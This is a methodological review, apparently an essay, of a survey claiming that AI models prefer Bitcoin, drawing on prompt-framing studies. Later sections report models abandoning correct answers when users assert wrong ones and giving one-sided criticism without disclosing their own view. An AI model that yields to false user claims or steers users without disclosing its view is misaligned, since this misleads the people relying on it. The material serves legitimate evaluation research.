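The system prompt also states that the model is "not required to be neutral" and that, if one option is superior, it should say so directly. Four of the seven savings scenarios then include a request for a single instrument. These instructions mostly restrict the form of the answer. The first makes "it depends" less likely, and the second rules out a mixed portfolio, which financial advisers usually recommend for long-term savings.

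Asking a model to pick one option doesn't show how much of it the model would hold. In a separate test, Wu had Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, divide a budget among nine instruments for 324 investor profiles. Bitcoin received 8.47% of the money on average, and nothing in 44% of the profiles. The 8.47% isn't comparable with the institute's 79.1%, because Wu tested one model giving advice to human investors. Unlike most of the institute's questions, though, the allocation format can distinguish a small stake in Bitcoin from a decision to put everything into it.

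### The seven savings scenarios

Some of the savings scenarios add conditions of their own. The table summarizes all seven, with the wording that matters most in each.

| Scenario | The agent's task | Main kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term reserve | Store 100,000 units for five years, preserving their purchasing power | Emphasis |
| Inflation protection | Protect 50,000 units from a long-term loss of purchasing power | Emphasis |
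| Savings without intermediaries | Store 20,000 units with as little dependence as possible on any one third party | Constraint, in a weak form |
| Operational treasury | Choose the core of a 500,000-unit treasury that needs both daily liquidity and long-term value | Role and emphasis |
| Transfer to a successor | Store 200,000 units for 10 to 20 years, with no management and no reliance on any one institution | Constraint |
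| Emergency reserve | Keep 30,000 units that hold their value and convert quickly | Constraint |
| Several jurisdictions | Store 75,000 units outside any one country's monetary policy or banking system | Constraint |

The last of these excludes the most answers. The agent works in several countries and wants to store its earnings without tying them to "any single country's monetary policy" or banking system. This rules out dollar cash, because the American central bank's policy affects its value. It rules out dollar deposits for the same reason, and because they depend on the banking system. A dollar stablecoin may avoid the need for a bank account, but it follows the dollar, so it is ruled out too. Treasury bills are also tied to the dollar, and switching to Swiss francs would tie the savings to a different country.

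Gold meets the survey's condition because no country controls its supply, and so do Bitcoin and ether. A basket of currencies held in several countries arguably qualifies, as does a worldwide share fund. On a literal reading even the euro might, because it belongs to no single country. But the wording excludes the most familiar kinds of money, along with the stablecoins that most models prefer for payments. A model that answers "Bitcoin" has followed its instructions. Its answer is some evidence that it prefers Bitcoin to gold, but almost no evidence of how it would choose between Bitcoin and the dollar.

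The conditions about institutions are a little looser. A bank deposit depends on the bank and a stablecoin such as USDC depends on its issuer, so both do poorly when the agent wants to minimize its reliance on any one party. Spreading the money over several banks would help, but that is harder in the successor scenario, where the arrangement has to last up to 20 years without anyone managing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's argument was that passing on a Bitcoin key means passing on just 256 bits of information, with no identity checks or approvals, which is a good answer to a question about money that has to outlive its owner.

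The emergency reserve question, by contrast, strongly favours a bank deposit or stablecoin over Bitcoin, because the money must hold its value and be available at short notice during the next three years. Gizmodo reported in its article on the survey that Bitcoin had fallen by as much as 50% from its October record, and an asset that can lose half its value within months is a poor emergency fund. The need for daily liquidity in the treasury scenario also favours deposits and stablecoins, so the institute did not tilt every savings question towards Bitcoin.

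### How much the conditions could explain

The Bitcoin Policy Institute reports the savings answers as one total, but that is enough for a worst-case calculation. With 36 models answering nine times each, every scenario drew 324 answers. Bitcoin received 1,794 of the 2,268 answers to all seven. Now suppose that it received every single answer in the three scenarios that penalize dependence on one institution or country. That would use up 972 of its answers and leave this share for the other four scenarios:

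(1,794 − 972) / (2,268 − 972) = 822 / 1,296 = 63.4%.

So Bitcoin must have averaged at least 63.4% in the four scenarios without those conditions. The real figure is probably higher, because the models are unlikely to have all chosen Bitcoin every time in the other three. Stablecoins, which came second for savings, received only 153 answers in total, so they could have averaged at most 11.8% in those four. The conditions alone therefore cannot explain why Bitcoin won.

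Setting aside the inflation scenario along with the other three lowers the floor for the remaining scenarios to 51.2%, and setting aside the five-year reserve as well lowers it to 26.9%. Excluding those two seems too strict, though. Inflation is an ordinary worry for savers, and gold, shares and inflation-linked bonds all remain possible answers to it.

The floor is lower for the newer models. In the follow-up, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Store of Value*, Bitcoin received 580 of 819 savings answers, with 117 answers per scenario. The same calculation gives (580 − 351) / 468, or 48.9%.

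The follow-up also gives counts for each model, and these vary widely. Each of the 13 models gave 63 savings answers, 27 of them in the three constrained scenarios. Two models chose Bitcoin only 26 and 25 times, so the constraints could in principle account for all of their Bitcoin answers. Two others chose it 54 times each, so they picked it in at least 75% of their answers to the other four scenarios. The preference therefore clearly extends beyond the questions that exclude the dollar for some models, but the published totals aren't enough to establish this for others.

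An equivalent calculation isn't possible for the system prompt, because it preceded every answer in both rounds, so no answers without it exist for comparison.

### What the judge's rules do to the answers

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's rules for the judge model narrow the answers further. A split allocation counts as its largest part. An agent that puts 40% in Bitcoin, 35% in a dollar stablecoin and 25% in Treasury bills counts as choosing Bitcoin, even though 60% of its money is in dollar assets. The judge also has to put conditional answers, such as "Bitcoin if the agent can keep its own keys, otherwise a stablecoin", into one category.

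The rule about tokenized assets matters less for savings. Even if all 96 tokenized-asset answers had been for Treasury bills, which an agent with a brokerage account could own without a token, counting them as fiat would have raised the fiat share only from 6.0% to 10.3%.

The institute calls the judge "independent", but it is Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the same family as a third of the models in the survey and also classified its own answers. The risk that it might favour answers from its own family seems minor here, because identifying which money an answer recommends leaves less room for favouritism than grading the answer's quality. The judge also didn't especially favour its own answers, which had the highest unclassified rate of any model's.

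A consistent misreading would be a bigger problem. If the judge tended to treat long, hedged discussions of Bitcoin as recommendations, it would do so for all 36 models, and repeating the survey with the same judge would repeat the error. Using a second judge from another developer or sorting a few hundred answers by hand could help reveal this. The judge also gave a confidence score for each answer, which could show how many were borderline, but the headline percentages give every answer equal weight. These concerns don't make it likely that the judge created a lead as large as Bitcoin's for savings, but they matter more where the categories are close, as Bitcoin and stablecoins are for settlement.

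### Neutral wording and agreement between developers

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's press release, *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026), describes the scenarios as "designed to be neutral", and the institute's results page adds that no prompt mentioned Bitcoin or suggested a specific currency. The system prompt and the savings scenarios are consistent with that, as they name no currency.

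A question can favour an answer without naming it. If a researcher asked people to name a long yellow fruit that they peel by hand, most would say banana, and the researcher could truthfully report that no prompt had mentioned bananas. The 75,000-unit scenario is a little like this, because its description fits several answers but not the dollar. This objection is much weaker for the five-year reserve, where the scenario excludes no currency and only the system prompt adds a slant.

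The institute also stresses that Bitcoin led for savings among models from all six developers, which makes it unlikely that one company's training methods produced the result. The models' answers varied a good deal on other questions, and Bitcoin was the top choice overall for only 22 of the 36. Since all the models had the same system prompt, the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Given the same eight criteria, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini chose fiat money in 30.6% of its answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

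Agreement between different developers' models is weaker evidence that the prompt had no effect, because a prompt that every model reads can push them all in the same direction. When Wu asked nine models to rank the eight instruments from the standpoint of an autonomous economic agent, every usable ranking put Bitcoin in the top three, but only 9.0% of the same models' rankings did when the question was which instruments are reliable as money.

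## Experiments that change the frame of the money question

The 100% and 9.0% figures come from an experiment that changed only the frame and kept the models and options the same. Wu ran it in May 2026, two months after the Bitcoin Policy Institute released its survey, and reports no outside funding or competing interests. The experiment is part of the behavioral half of Wu's audit; in the other half, Wu examines the internals of one of the models.

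### Eight frames, one list of options

Wu tested nine models from seven developers: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick, and two of Google's Gemma models. Each model ranked eight named instruments from best to worst: dollar cash, a bank deposit, Treasury bills (US government debt repaid within a year), gold, Bitcoin, ether, stocks and real estate. Every model did this ten times under each of eight frames, at temperature 0 and with the options in random order, for a total of 90 rankings per frame and 720 in all.

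This is where Bitcoin came on average under five of the frames, with 1 as the best place and 8 as the worst:

| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank | What the frame mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable money | 5.01 | A criterion |
| Store of value | 5.38 | A purpose |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | A purpose, and by implication a holder such as a central bank |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | Circumstances that may disable some options |
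| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | A role |

Random ordering would give Bitcoin a mean rank of 4.5. The models therefore placed it slightly below the middle as money and well below the middle as a reserve asset, but at or near the top in a crisis or for an agent. They put Bitcoin in the top three in 2.2% of rankings under the least favorable frame and in 100% under the agent frame.

Under the agent frame, Bitcoin never ranked below third and had a mean rank of 1.20, so it must have come first in roughly 80 to 90% of the rankings. The lower figure applies if it came second in all the others, and the higher if it came third. As a store of value, it reached the top three in 24.7% of rankings, so it can't have come first more often than that. Advocacy groups on either side could have cited accurate results from these nine models to support their case by choosing the frame.

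The 90 rankings behind each number are weaker evidence than they seem. At temperature 0, the repetitions differ only in the order of the options, apart from some randomness on the developers' servers. They test whether that order matters, but not whether another sentence with the same meaning would produce the same ranking. The difference between 5.01 and 5.38 could easily come from the particular wording. A drop from about 5 to 1.20 is much harder to explain that way, although all nine models were given the same wording.

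### What the agent frame changes

The move from 5.01 to 1.20 is the effect of role wording alone only if the rest of the question stayed the same. "Reliable as money" names a criterion, and a question about what an autonomous agent should use or hold may not name one. If the agent prompt leaves the criterion out, the model has to infer what an agent needs before ranking anything, and some of the shift comes from the missing criterion. According to Wu's paper, an accompanying archive will contain the prompts and tests of paraphrases. The exact wording matters because a single added clause, such as one about operating without a bank, would add a constraint as well as change the role.

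The list of options also favors Bitcoin under this frame because it includes no stablecoin. Of the eight instruments, only Bitcoin and ether are digital tokens that a software agent could hold using just a key. If the models reasoned this way, they were effectively choosing between two options, and they preferred Bitcoin.

In the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey, models picked stablecoins more often than Bitcoin for both payments and settlement, which suggests how much adding a dollar stablecoin to Wu's list could matter. GPT-4.1, the only model in both the survey and Wu's frame experiment, picked stablecoins in 40.9% of its survey answers and Bitcoin in 37.3%, according to the institute's breakdown by model. With a stablecoin on Wu's list, Bitcoin might still have come first when an agent's goal was to save, but probably not when it needed to pay a bill.

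The crisis frame is similarly ambiguous. Capital controls are government limits on moving money abroad, and they work largely through banks. Bitcoin is an obvious way around them because people can hold and send it without a bank. In an ordinary market crash, however, Bitcoin's volatility makes it an odd choice, and cash or Treasury bills look better. A frame that covers both situations can't show whether the models choose Bitcoin in crises generally or only when the government has restricted the alternatives.

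### Names and attributes

Wu also tested whether the models were responding to the word "Bitcoin" or to Bitcoin's attributes. Wu kept the purpose fixed at reliable money and gave each instrument a profile of attributes. Wu coded Bitcoin as decentralized with a fixed supply, and Treasury bills as having government backing, high liquidity, a history of more than 50 years and a yield.

The nine models ranked the instruments in five versions:

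- with their real names and real attributes
- with real attributes but no names
- with real names, but with the attributes of Bitcoin and Treasury bills swapped
- with no names and the same swap
- with Bitcoin renamed "Bitstone", an invented cryptocurrency.

Averaging the nine models' mean ranks gives these results:

| Version | Bitcoin | Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, real attributes | 4.95 | 3.21 |
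| No names, real attributes | 5.36 | 3.12 |
| Real names, swapped attributes | 4.47 | 5.27 |
| No names, swapped attributes | 3.22 | 5.15 |
| "Bitstone" in place of Bitcoin | 5.45 | 2.92 |

Wu concludes that the rankings track the instruments' functional properties, not their names. The results from the unnamed versions fit this conclusion, but almost no other result was possible, because without names, swapping two profiles only moves them to different lines of a shuffled list. The ranks should trade places, and they nearly did, which is a useful check that the models rank the same descriptions consistently.

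The named swap is the harder test, and its results are mixed. Treasury bills fell about two places when given Bitcoin's attributes, despite their famous name. Bitcoin rose only half a place when given the attributes of Treasury bills, while an unnamed instrument with those attributes ranked more than a place higher. Some models apparently ranked Bitcoin lower because of its name or discounted the description of it as government-backed. Gemma 3 27B moved Bitcoin down from 6.30 to 7.56, almost the bottom of the list, after Bitcoin was given the better attributes.

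Bitstone supports Wu's conclusion better. If the models had a weakness for anything that looked like a new digital currency, Bitstone should have done well. It came in at 5.45, close to the unnamed instrument with the same attributes and half a place below Bitcoin itself. The name Bitcoin was therefore worth little under this frame. (The name Bitstone does sound like a cryptocurrency, so it isn't quite a neutral label.)

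Claude Opus 4.7 was the exception throughout. It ranked gold first and Bitcoin second or third on average, and it gave Bitstone an average rank of 2.90. When Bitcoin received the attributes of Treasury bills, its average rank from Claude Opus fell from 2.60 to 4.00. When neither profile had a name, eight of the models rated the Treasury profile above the Bitcoin profile, while Claude Opus rated the Bitcoin profile higher. This looks like a real preference for scarce, decentralized assets, at least in this set-up. It also fits the institute's finding that Anthropic's models chose Bitcoin more than other developers' models did.

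The eight instruments still have too few distinct profiles to separate the effects of eight attributes. Wu's coding gives a bank deposit and a Treasury bill identical profiles, which leaves only seven. Government backing and high liquidity also tend to occur together (correlation 0.77). The swap avoids some of this problem by moving a whole profile at once, but Wu swapped only one pair of instruments.

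One of Wu's coding decisions counts against Bitcoin by crediting only gold with having no counterparty. Wu denies Bitcoin this credit because many people hold it through an exchange, and calls the coding conservative. Models in the institute's survey usually assumed instead that the agent would hold its own keys. Both assumptions are defensible, and a list of attributes builds in one or the other before any model answers.

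### Good money and good investments

In a separate panel, Wu gave 11 models from eight developers three ranking questions: which instruments are reliable as money, which are trustworthy as a store of value, and which are best to hold for ten years. The list of options changed too, with balances at the payment companies PayPal and Alipay in place of stocks and real estate. Each model answered each question five times at temperature 0. Bitcoin's mean ranks were:

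| Model | Reliable money | Store of value | Ten-year hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7.0 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
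| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Every model ranked Bitcoin in the bottom half as money and as a store of value. But three ranked it first every time as an asset to hold for ten years, and Mistral Large did so almost every time. When Wu asked the models to choose between Bitcoin and Treasury bills, however, all 11 chose Treasury bills all five times.

These answers don't contradict each other, because Wu describes the direct choice as a comparison of monetary reliability. Someone can think Treasury bills are the more reliable money and still expect Bitcoin to be worth more in ten years. The models would have contradicted themselves only if they had ranked Bitcoin first and then preferred Treasury bills for the same ten-year hold, but the direct choice was not about a ten-year hold.

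The gap between the second and third questions is more interesting because they mean nearly the same thing in casual speech, where a store of value is something to hold for years. But "trustworthy" draws attention to what could go wrong, while "best to hold" prompts a guess about returns. The options also matter, because the list excluded stocks and real estate, leaving Bitcoin, ether and gold as the only instruments with much chance of a large gain over ten years. Some of these models might have put an index fund first if Wu had offered one.

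A model's average rank can also look definite when the model has no settled answer. DeepSeek R1's mean rank for the ten-year hold was 5.0, but its individual ranks varied between 1 and 7, even at temperature 0. Five repetitions are too few to say much about a model whose answers vary this much.

Claude Opus 4.7's ranking of Bitcoin as reliable money was the least stable result. Bitcoin's mean rank was 2.60 in the main audit, ahead of dollar cash, but 6.6 in the panel, which stated the same purpose. Replacing stocks and real estate with PayPal and Alipay balances could have lowered Bitcoin by at most two places, to 4.6, if it had ranked above both old options and below both new ones. The remaining drop of about two places must come from something else, perhaps the attribute profiles or the wording of the prompt. Claude Opus also chose Treasury bills over Bitcoin in all five direct comparisons,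 although it had ranked Bitcoin higher in the main audit. Both questions concerned reliability as money, so a change in purpose doesn't account for that reversal.

### Why 24.7% and 79.1% are hard to compare

Under the store-of-value frame, 24.7% of rankings in Wu's main group of nine models had Bitcoin in the top three. In the institute's savings questions, which carry the same label, Bitcoin was the single choice in 79.1% of answers. The measures differ in a way that makes the gap even wider, since coming first is harder than coming third. But a good deal else differs:

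| | Wu's store-of-value frame | The institute's savings questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine | 36, with GPT-4.1 the only one in both |
| Options | Eight named instruments, no stablecoin | None listed |
| Answer | A ranking of all eight | One instrument, with reasons, which a judge model then sorted |
| Sampling | Temperature 0, ten shuffled lists | Three temperatures, three seeds |
| Questions | One frame | Seven scenarios after a shared system prompt |

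The two studies also use different lists of properties. Counterparty risk is almost the only property on both lists, and Wu's coding gives Bitcoin no advantage on it.

The difference in models probably explains only part of the gap, because Wu's nine models aren't unusually hostile to Bitcoin. When given the role of an autonomous agent, they put it first in 80 to 90% of rankings, about as often as the institute's 36 models chose it for savings. Without that role, they didn't favor it as a store of value.

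The answer format might matter more. A ranking forces the model to consider every instrument on the list, while an open question lets it name one without considering the rest. As a side check, Wu collected ten answers of at most 300 tokens from Gemma 3 27B to open-ended requests for advice. None recommended Bitcoin first or gave it a substantial section. Ten short answers from one fairly small model can't settle the point, but they suggest that open questions alone don't produce the institute's result.

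Wu also found that a model's apparent preference can depend on how its choice is measured, even when the role and purpose stay the same. Gemma 3 27B made pairwise choices between Bitcoin and seven other assets, with each pair shown in both orders. When the model wrote out its choice, Bitcoin won 11 of 14 times. When Wu instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the assets' names, Bitcoin won only two of the seven pairs.

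The shared label is probably the largest source of confusion. Wu's panel was about trustworthiness as a store of value, but most of the institute's savings scenarios are closer to the frames in which Wu's models favored Bitcoin. The institute's system prompt introduces the autonomous agent, some scenarios have long horizons like Wu's ten-year hold, and scenarios that discourage dependence on one institution or country raise much the same problem as Wu's capital controls frame.

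Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both the survey and the panel. In the panel, it ranked Bitcoin fifth as a store of value but first when the question was about ten years. The Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes a survey answer in which the model argues that every five-year period of holding Bitcoin has so far ended in a real gain, and that the possible losses are limited while the possible gains are not. This argument is about investment returns, so the model may have been answering the ten-year question in the survey too.

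### No stable preference, or eight different questions?

In the frame experiment, Bitcoin's average position moves by almost five places out of a possible seven. A ranking that moves this much seems to provide little information about Bitcoin itself, so one could conclude that these models have no stable preference about it.

The instruction was not to rank the instruments by how much the model likes them. A reserve asset, a way around capital controls and a currency for software are different jobs, and it would be strange if one instrument held the same rank in all of them. A mechanic asked to rank eight vehicles for a school run, a desert crossing and a house move would also change the order each time, and nobody would take that as a sign of unstable preferences.

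Most of the results fit this second reading. An informed person could have predicted the direction of the changes, with Bitcoin doing worst as a reserve asset and much better when banks are a problem. The nine models agreed closely under the agent frame, whereas preferences invented on the spot might have varied more from model to model. The unnamed profiles kept nearly the same ranks when their order in the list changed. These models seem to judge instruments fairly consistently by their properties, and to weigh those properties differently for different uses.

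The second reading can't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 moved Bitcoin by four places for the same purpose, or why Gemma 3 27B favored different assets when Wu read its choice in a different way. On the available evidence, these are failures of consistency. The frame experiment was poorly suited to detecting such failures because it had so few wordings for each purpose. With ten paraphrases of each frame, researchers could compare how much ranks change between purposes with how much they change within one. If "reliable money" gave ranks from 3 to 7 depending on the phrasing, the difference between it and "store of value" would mean very little.

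The models may also agree under the agent frame because their training text includes years of enthusiasm about cryptocurrency as the natural money for machines. A model could put Bitcoin first for an autonomous agent because the two ideas often appear together, without working out what the agent needs. Its answer would be as consistent across repetitions as a reasoned one, and other models trained on similar text would give the same answer.

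Wu concludes that an asset preference "is not a context-free trait of a model". Both readings fit this conclusion, but they lead to different predictions for a more detailed question. If the models work out what an agent needs, their answers should change when the prompt says that the agent has an owner, a working bank account and bills in dollars. If they mostly associate AI agents with Bitcoin, Bitcoin should stay near the top.

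Nobody seems to have published that test on the institute's 28 scenarios, although it would take little work because the prompts are public. A researcher could add the owner and the bank account to the system prompt, keep everything else the same, and run the seven savings questions again. A second version could remove the agent role but keep the eight criteria, which would separate the influence of the role from that of the criteria. The two have so far always appeared together in the institute's data.

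## Wording experiments in surveys of opinions, values and financial judgment

Researchers have also found framing effects, some of them large, in surveys about politics, hiring, vaccines and investing. Giving a model a new task or role often changes its answers a lot. Rewording a question usually has a smaller effect, though in a few cases it is surprisingly large.

### Choosing a side and giving advice

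A model may behave quite differently when a researcher forces it to pick a side than when a person asks it for help. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 220 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake.

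Each model first chose between two opposing answers, six times per question, and its usual choice counted as its own position. In fresh conversations, a user then brought the same question in one of three ways:

- The user names a side and asks for the strongest case for it.
- The user describes a decision that somebody else faces, mentions leaning toward one side, and asks for help thinking it through.
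- The user faces the decision personally, and again mentions leaning toward one side.

The researchers ran each version for both sides. Two judge models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the model's own position. Let *a* be the score when the user's side matches the model's, and *b* the score when it doesn't. Then:

influence of the model's position = (a + b) / 2

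influence of the user's side = (a − b) / 2

A model that scores +3 and −1 gets 1 for its own influence and 2 for the user's, so it mostly goes along with the user but tilts its replies somewhat toward its own view. A model that deferred completely would get 0 and 4, and one that ignored the user could reach 4 and 0.

When the user asked for a one-sided case, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. The user's side had an average influence of 3.87, and the model's own position had almost none. All six complied less when the user asked for help with a decision. The user's influence was about half a point lower when the decision was the user's own than when it was somebody else's.

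When giving advice on public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B looked almost identical as advisers, declining to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies. But in the forced choice, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on only 4%.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey was closer to the forced choice, so its tally may give a weak view like Claude's the same weight as a firm one like Muse's.

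Counting final recommendations can also miss some of a model's influence. When users asked about somebody else's decision, the models gave one-sided criticism of the user's position in 46% of replies if they disagreed with it and in 16% if they agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own.

These conversations show how much an adviser's answers can differ from an advocate's, but not how either would compare with an autonomous agent's, because the model had no resources to manage in any of them.

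### Giving the model a role

Roles that seem interchangeable can change a model's judgments. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs so that the two letters in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rated 600 pairs in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

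The role significantly affected preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. The effect sizes were 0.37 for long-term versus short-term orientation, 0.34 for avoiding uncertainty and 0.29 for individualism. By the same measure, switching between four-, five- and six-point rating scales never had an effect above 0.09.

The result shows that a short role description matters, but it is weaker evidence that the models are inconsistent. Khan and colleagues call the change of role trivial and say the three roles shouldn't lead to different views of a letter's quality. That seems too strong, because a hiring manager has to work with the applicant afterwards and may reasonably care more about long-term plans than a coach does.

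When the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, preferences about long-term orientation shifted significantly, with an effect size of 0.77. Preferences on two other dimensions also shifted significantly. The letters and the rating scale were the same, so a survey that asks for an explanation first may get different answers from one that doesn't.

The same researchers also asked models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from each of 15 countries would. With an instruction adapted from earlier work, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from real national answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimization program then used example answers to write a better prompt, which lowered the ratio to 1.94. The models still did not imitate any nationality well, but testing only the first prompt would have made them look about three times worse.

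Assigning a role may also fail to produce the variety of answers that a real population gives. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested this with a regularity from opinion polls. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. It asked half the sample about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. Clinton was rated honest by 50% of people when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's rating fell from 68% to 60%. But the share of people who rated the two men differently was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Earlier researchers had found this near-equality, called the QQ equality, across 72 datasets.

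Quantum models of judgment predict the equality, but Kang shows that a much simpler process can also produce it. Suppose a fraction *r* of people just repeat their first answer, and everybody else answers the second question independently. If *p* and *q* are the shares who would say yes to each question when it comes first, the probability of two different answers is

(1 − r) × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q],

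whichever question comes first. Passing the test therefore wouldn't reveal how a model arrives at its answers.

In the pilot, the bigger problem was that the answers hardly varied. Kang read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model put nearly all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions when it evaluated them directly, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several of the test's verdicts.

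The pilot is a good reason to check how much a model's answers vary before treating its probabilities as the share of a simulated public that would give each answer. It used only one small model and eight pairs, so it can't show that such roles never help.

### System prompt or user message

Surveys usually put the model's role in the system prompt, but the same words could go in the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two placements by telling six models from 2024 whom they were talking to, using 50 descriptions such as socialist, Christian and union leader. For each audience, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative the text was.

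For each group, the researchers took the difference between the most and the least negative description across all audiences. They averaged these differences and called the result bias. This table shows how much higher the bias was when the audience appeared in the system prompt than when it appeared in the user's message:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
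| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The effect was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the users identified themselves in their own messages, the model gave both nearly the same bland description of centrists.

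The experiment changed the wording as well as the position of the text. The user's message began with "I am", followed by the description. The system prompt described whom the model was talking to and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". This extra instruction to adapt could account for much of the difference.

One published example supports this suspicion. It comes from a separate test in which the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources, such as organs for transplant. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in a stereotyped dialect and ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D. When the same information came in the user's message, it answered in standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D. The dialect looks like an overdone attempt to match an identity. Across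 the ranking tests, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku moved further from its baseline answers when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, although it measures compliance with rules rather than preferences. It placed the same essay-writing rules either in the system prompt or before the task in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and 5.1 points in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash and 1.8 points in a smaller Qwen model, and made no detectable difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

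Moving the same words therefore changes their effect, but the direction of the change depends on the model. If the same holds for preferences, moving the eight criteria out of the Bitcoin Policy Institute's system prompt might strengthen their effect in some models and weaken it in others.

### Rewording the question

The biggest effect of a paraphrase comes from a study of factual questions. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, gave seven downloadable models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. They kept the 1,415 cases, based on 100 questions, in which the model's first answer was correct. A follow-up message in English then named a wrong answer, either as a candidate or as the correct one, and in half the versions asked the model to check independently. The models switched to the wrong answer this often:

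| | No request to check | Request to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer described as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answer described as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

When the user called the wrong answer correct, the rate of switching rose by about 20 percentage points without the request to check and 40 points with it, for an average of 30.4. The request reduced switching, but much less when the user sounded certain. Adding a seemingly neutral safeguard can thus change the size of the effect a researcher is trying to measure.

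The average of 30.4 also combines three ways of phrasing the follow-up, which gave quite different results:

| Described as a candidate | Described as correct | Increase in switching |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X" | "Correct answer: X" | 42.5 points |
| "A possible answer is X" | "The correct answer is X" | 28.5 points |
| "Consider X as the candidate answer" | "Treat X as the correct answer" | 20.1 points |

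All three pairs make roughly the same contrast, but the first has more than twice the effect of the last. Each increase depends on both sentences in its row, so a small increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models were less susceptible to the false claim. The candidate version may already have swayed more of them.

The most extreme result came from follow-ups in Twi, a language of Ghana. Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong answer in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%) after the original message and in 2 of 48 (4.2%) after a paraphrase. This is one small model in one language. Even on the main test, the average effect of calling the answer correct ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points across the seven models.

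The paraphrase may also have sounded less certain than the original. Awuni and colleagues had native speakers review most of their follow-ups in each African language, and the reviewers sometimes disagreed about how strongly a sentence endorsed the answer.

Preferences may be even easier to shift than answers to factual questions, because they have no correct answer. Changing the order of the options can change a model's choice, at least when the choice is trivial. When Blumer and colleagues asked which of two baby names a model preferred, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first one 82% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for the other four models. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no position bias for names but picked the first of two invented cities only 39% of the time, so a test that used only names would have missed the effect of order on that model.

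The wording of the question also affected how much the order mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favor the first option more when given a command than when asked a question, and it leaned toward the second when the wording included a parenthesis. Wordings with decisive or judgmental verbs produced stronger tendencies toward one position than wordings about taste or feeling. Wordings that led the model to favor the first name usually had the same effect with cities, which suggests that the effects come from the wording rather than noise.

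### When wording matters little

A formal tone seems to matter much less. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines in the 2022 General Social Survey. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. A formal prompt generally led to better predictions than a casual one, but it also presented these facts as a labeled list, whereas the casual prompt used sentences.

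When the researchers tested the two changes separately, most of the effect came from the list. They measured agreement between predictions and real answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the list raised agreement by 0.102 in GPT-5.4-mini and 0.063 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Formal wording changed it by +0.023 and −0.014, respectively, neither distinguishable from zero.

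Formal wording seems more harmful when judged by the overall percentages that a preference survey reports. Huang and Lee calculated how many steps along the answer scale the predictions would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question, formal wording increased this distance by 0.137 steps, while the list reduced it by 0.090. A wording change can therefore make the overall percentages less accurate even when it barely affects how well the predictions match individual people.

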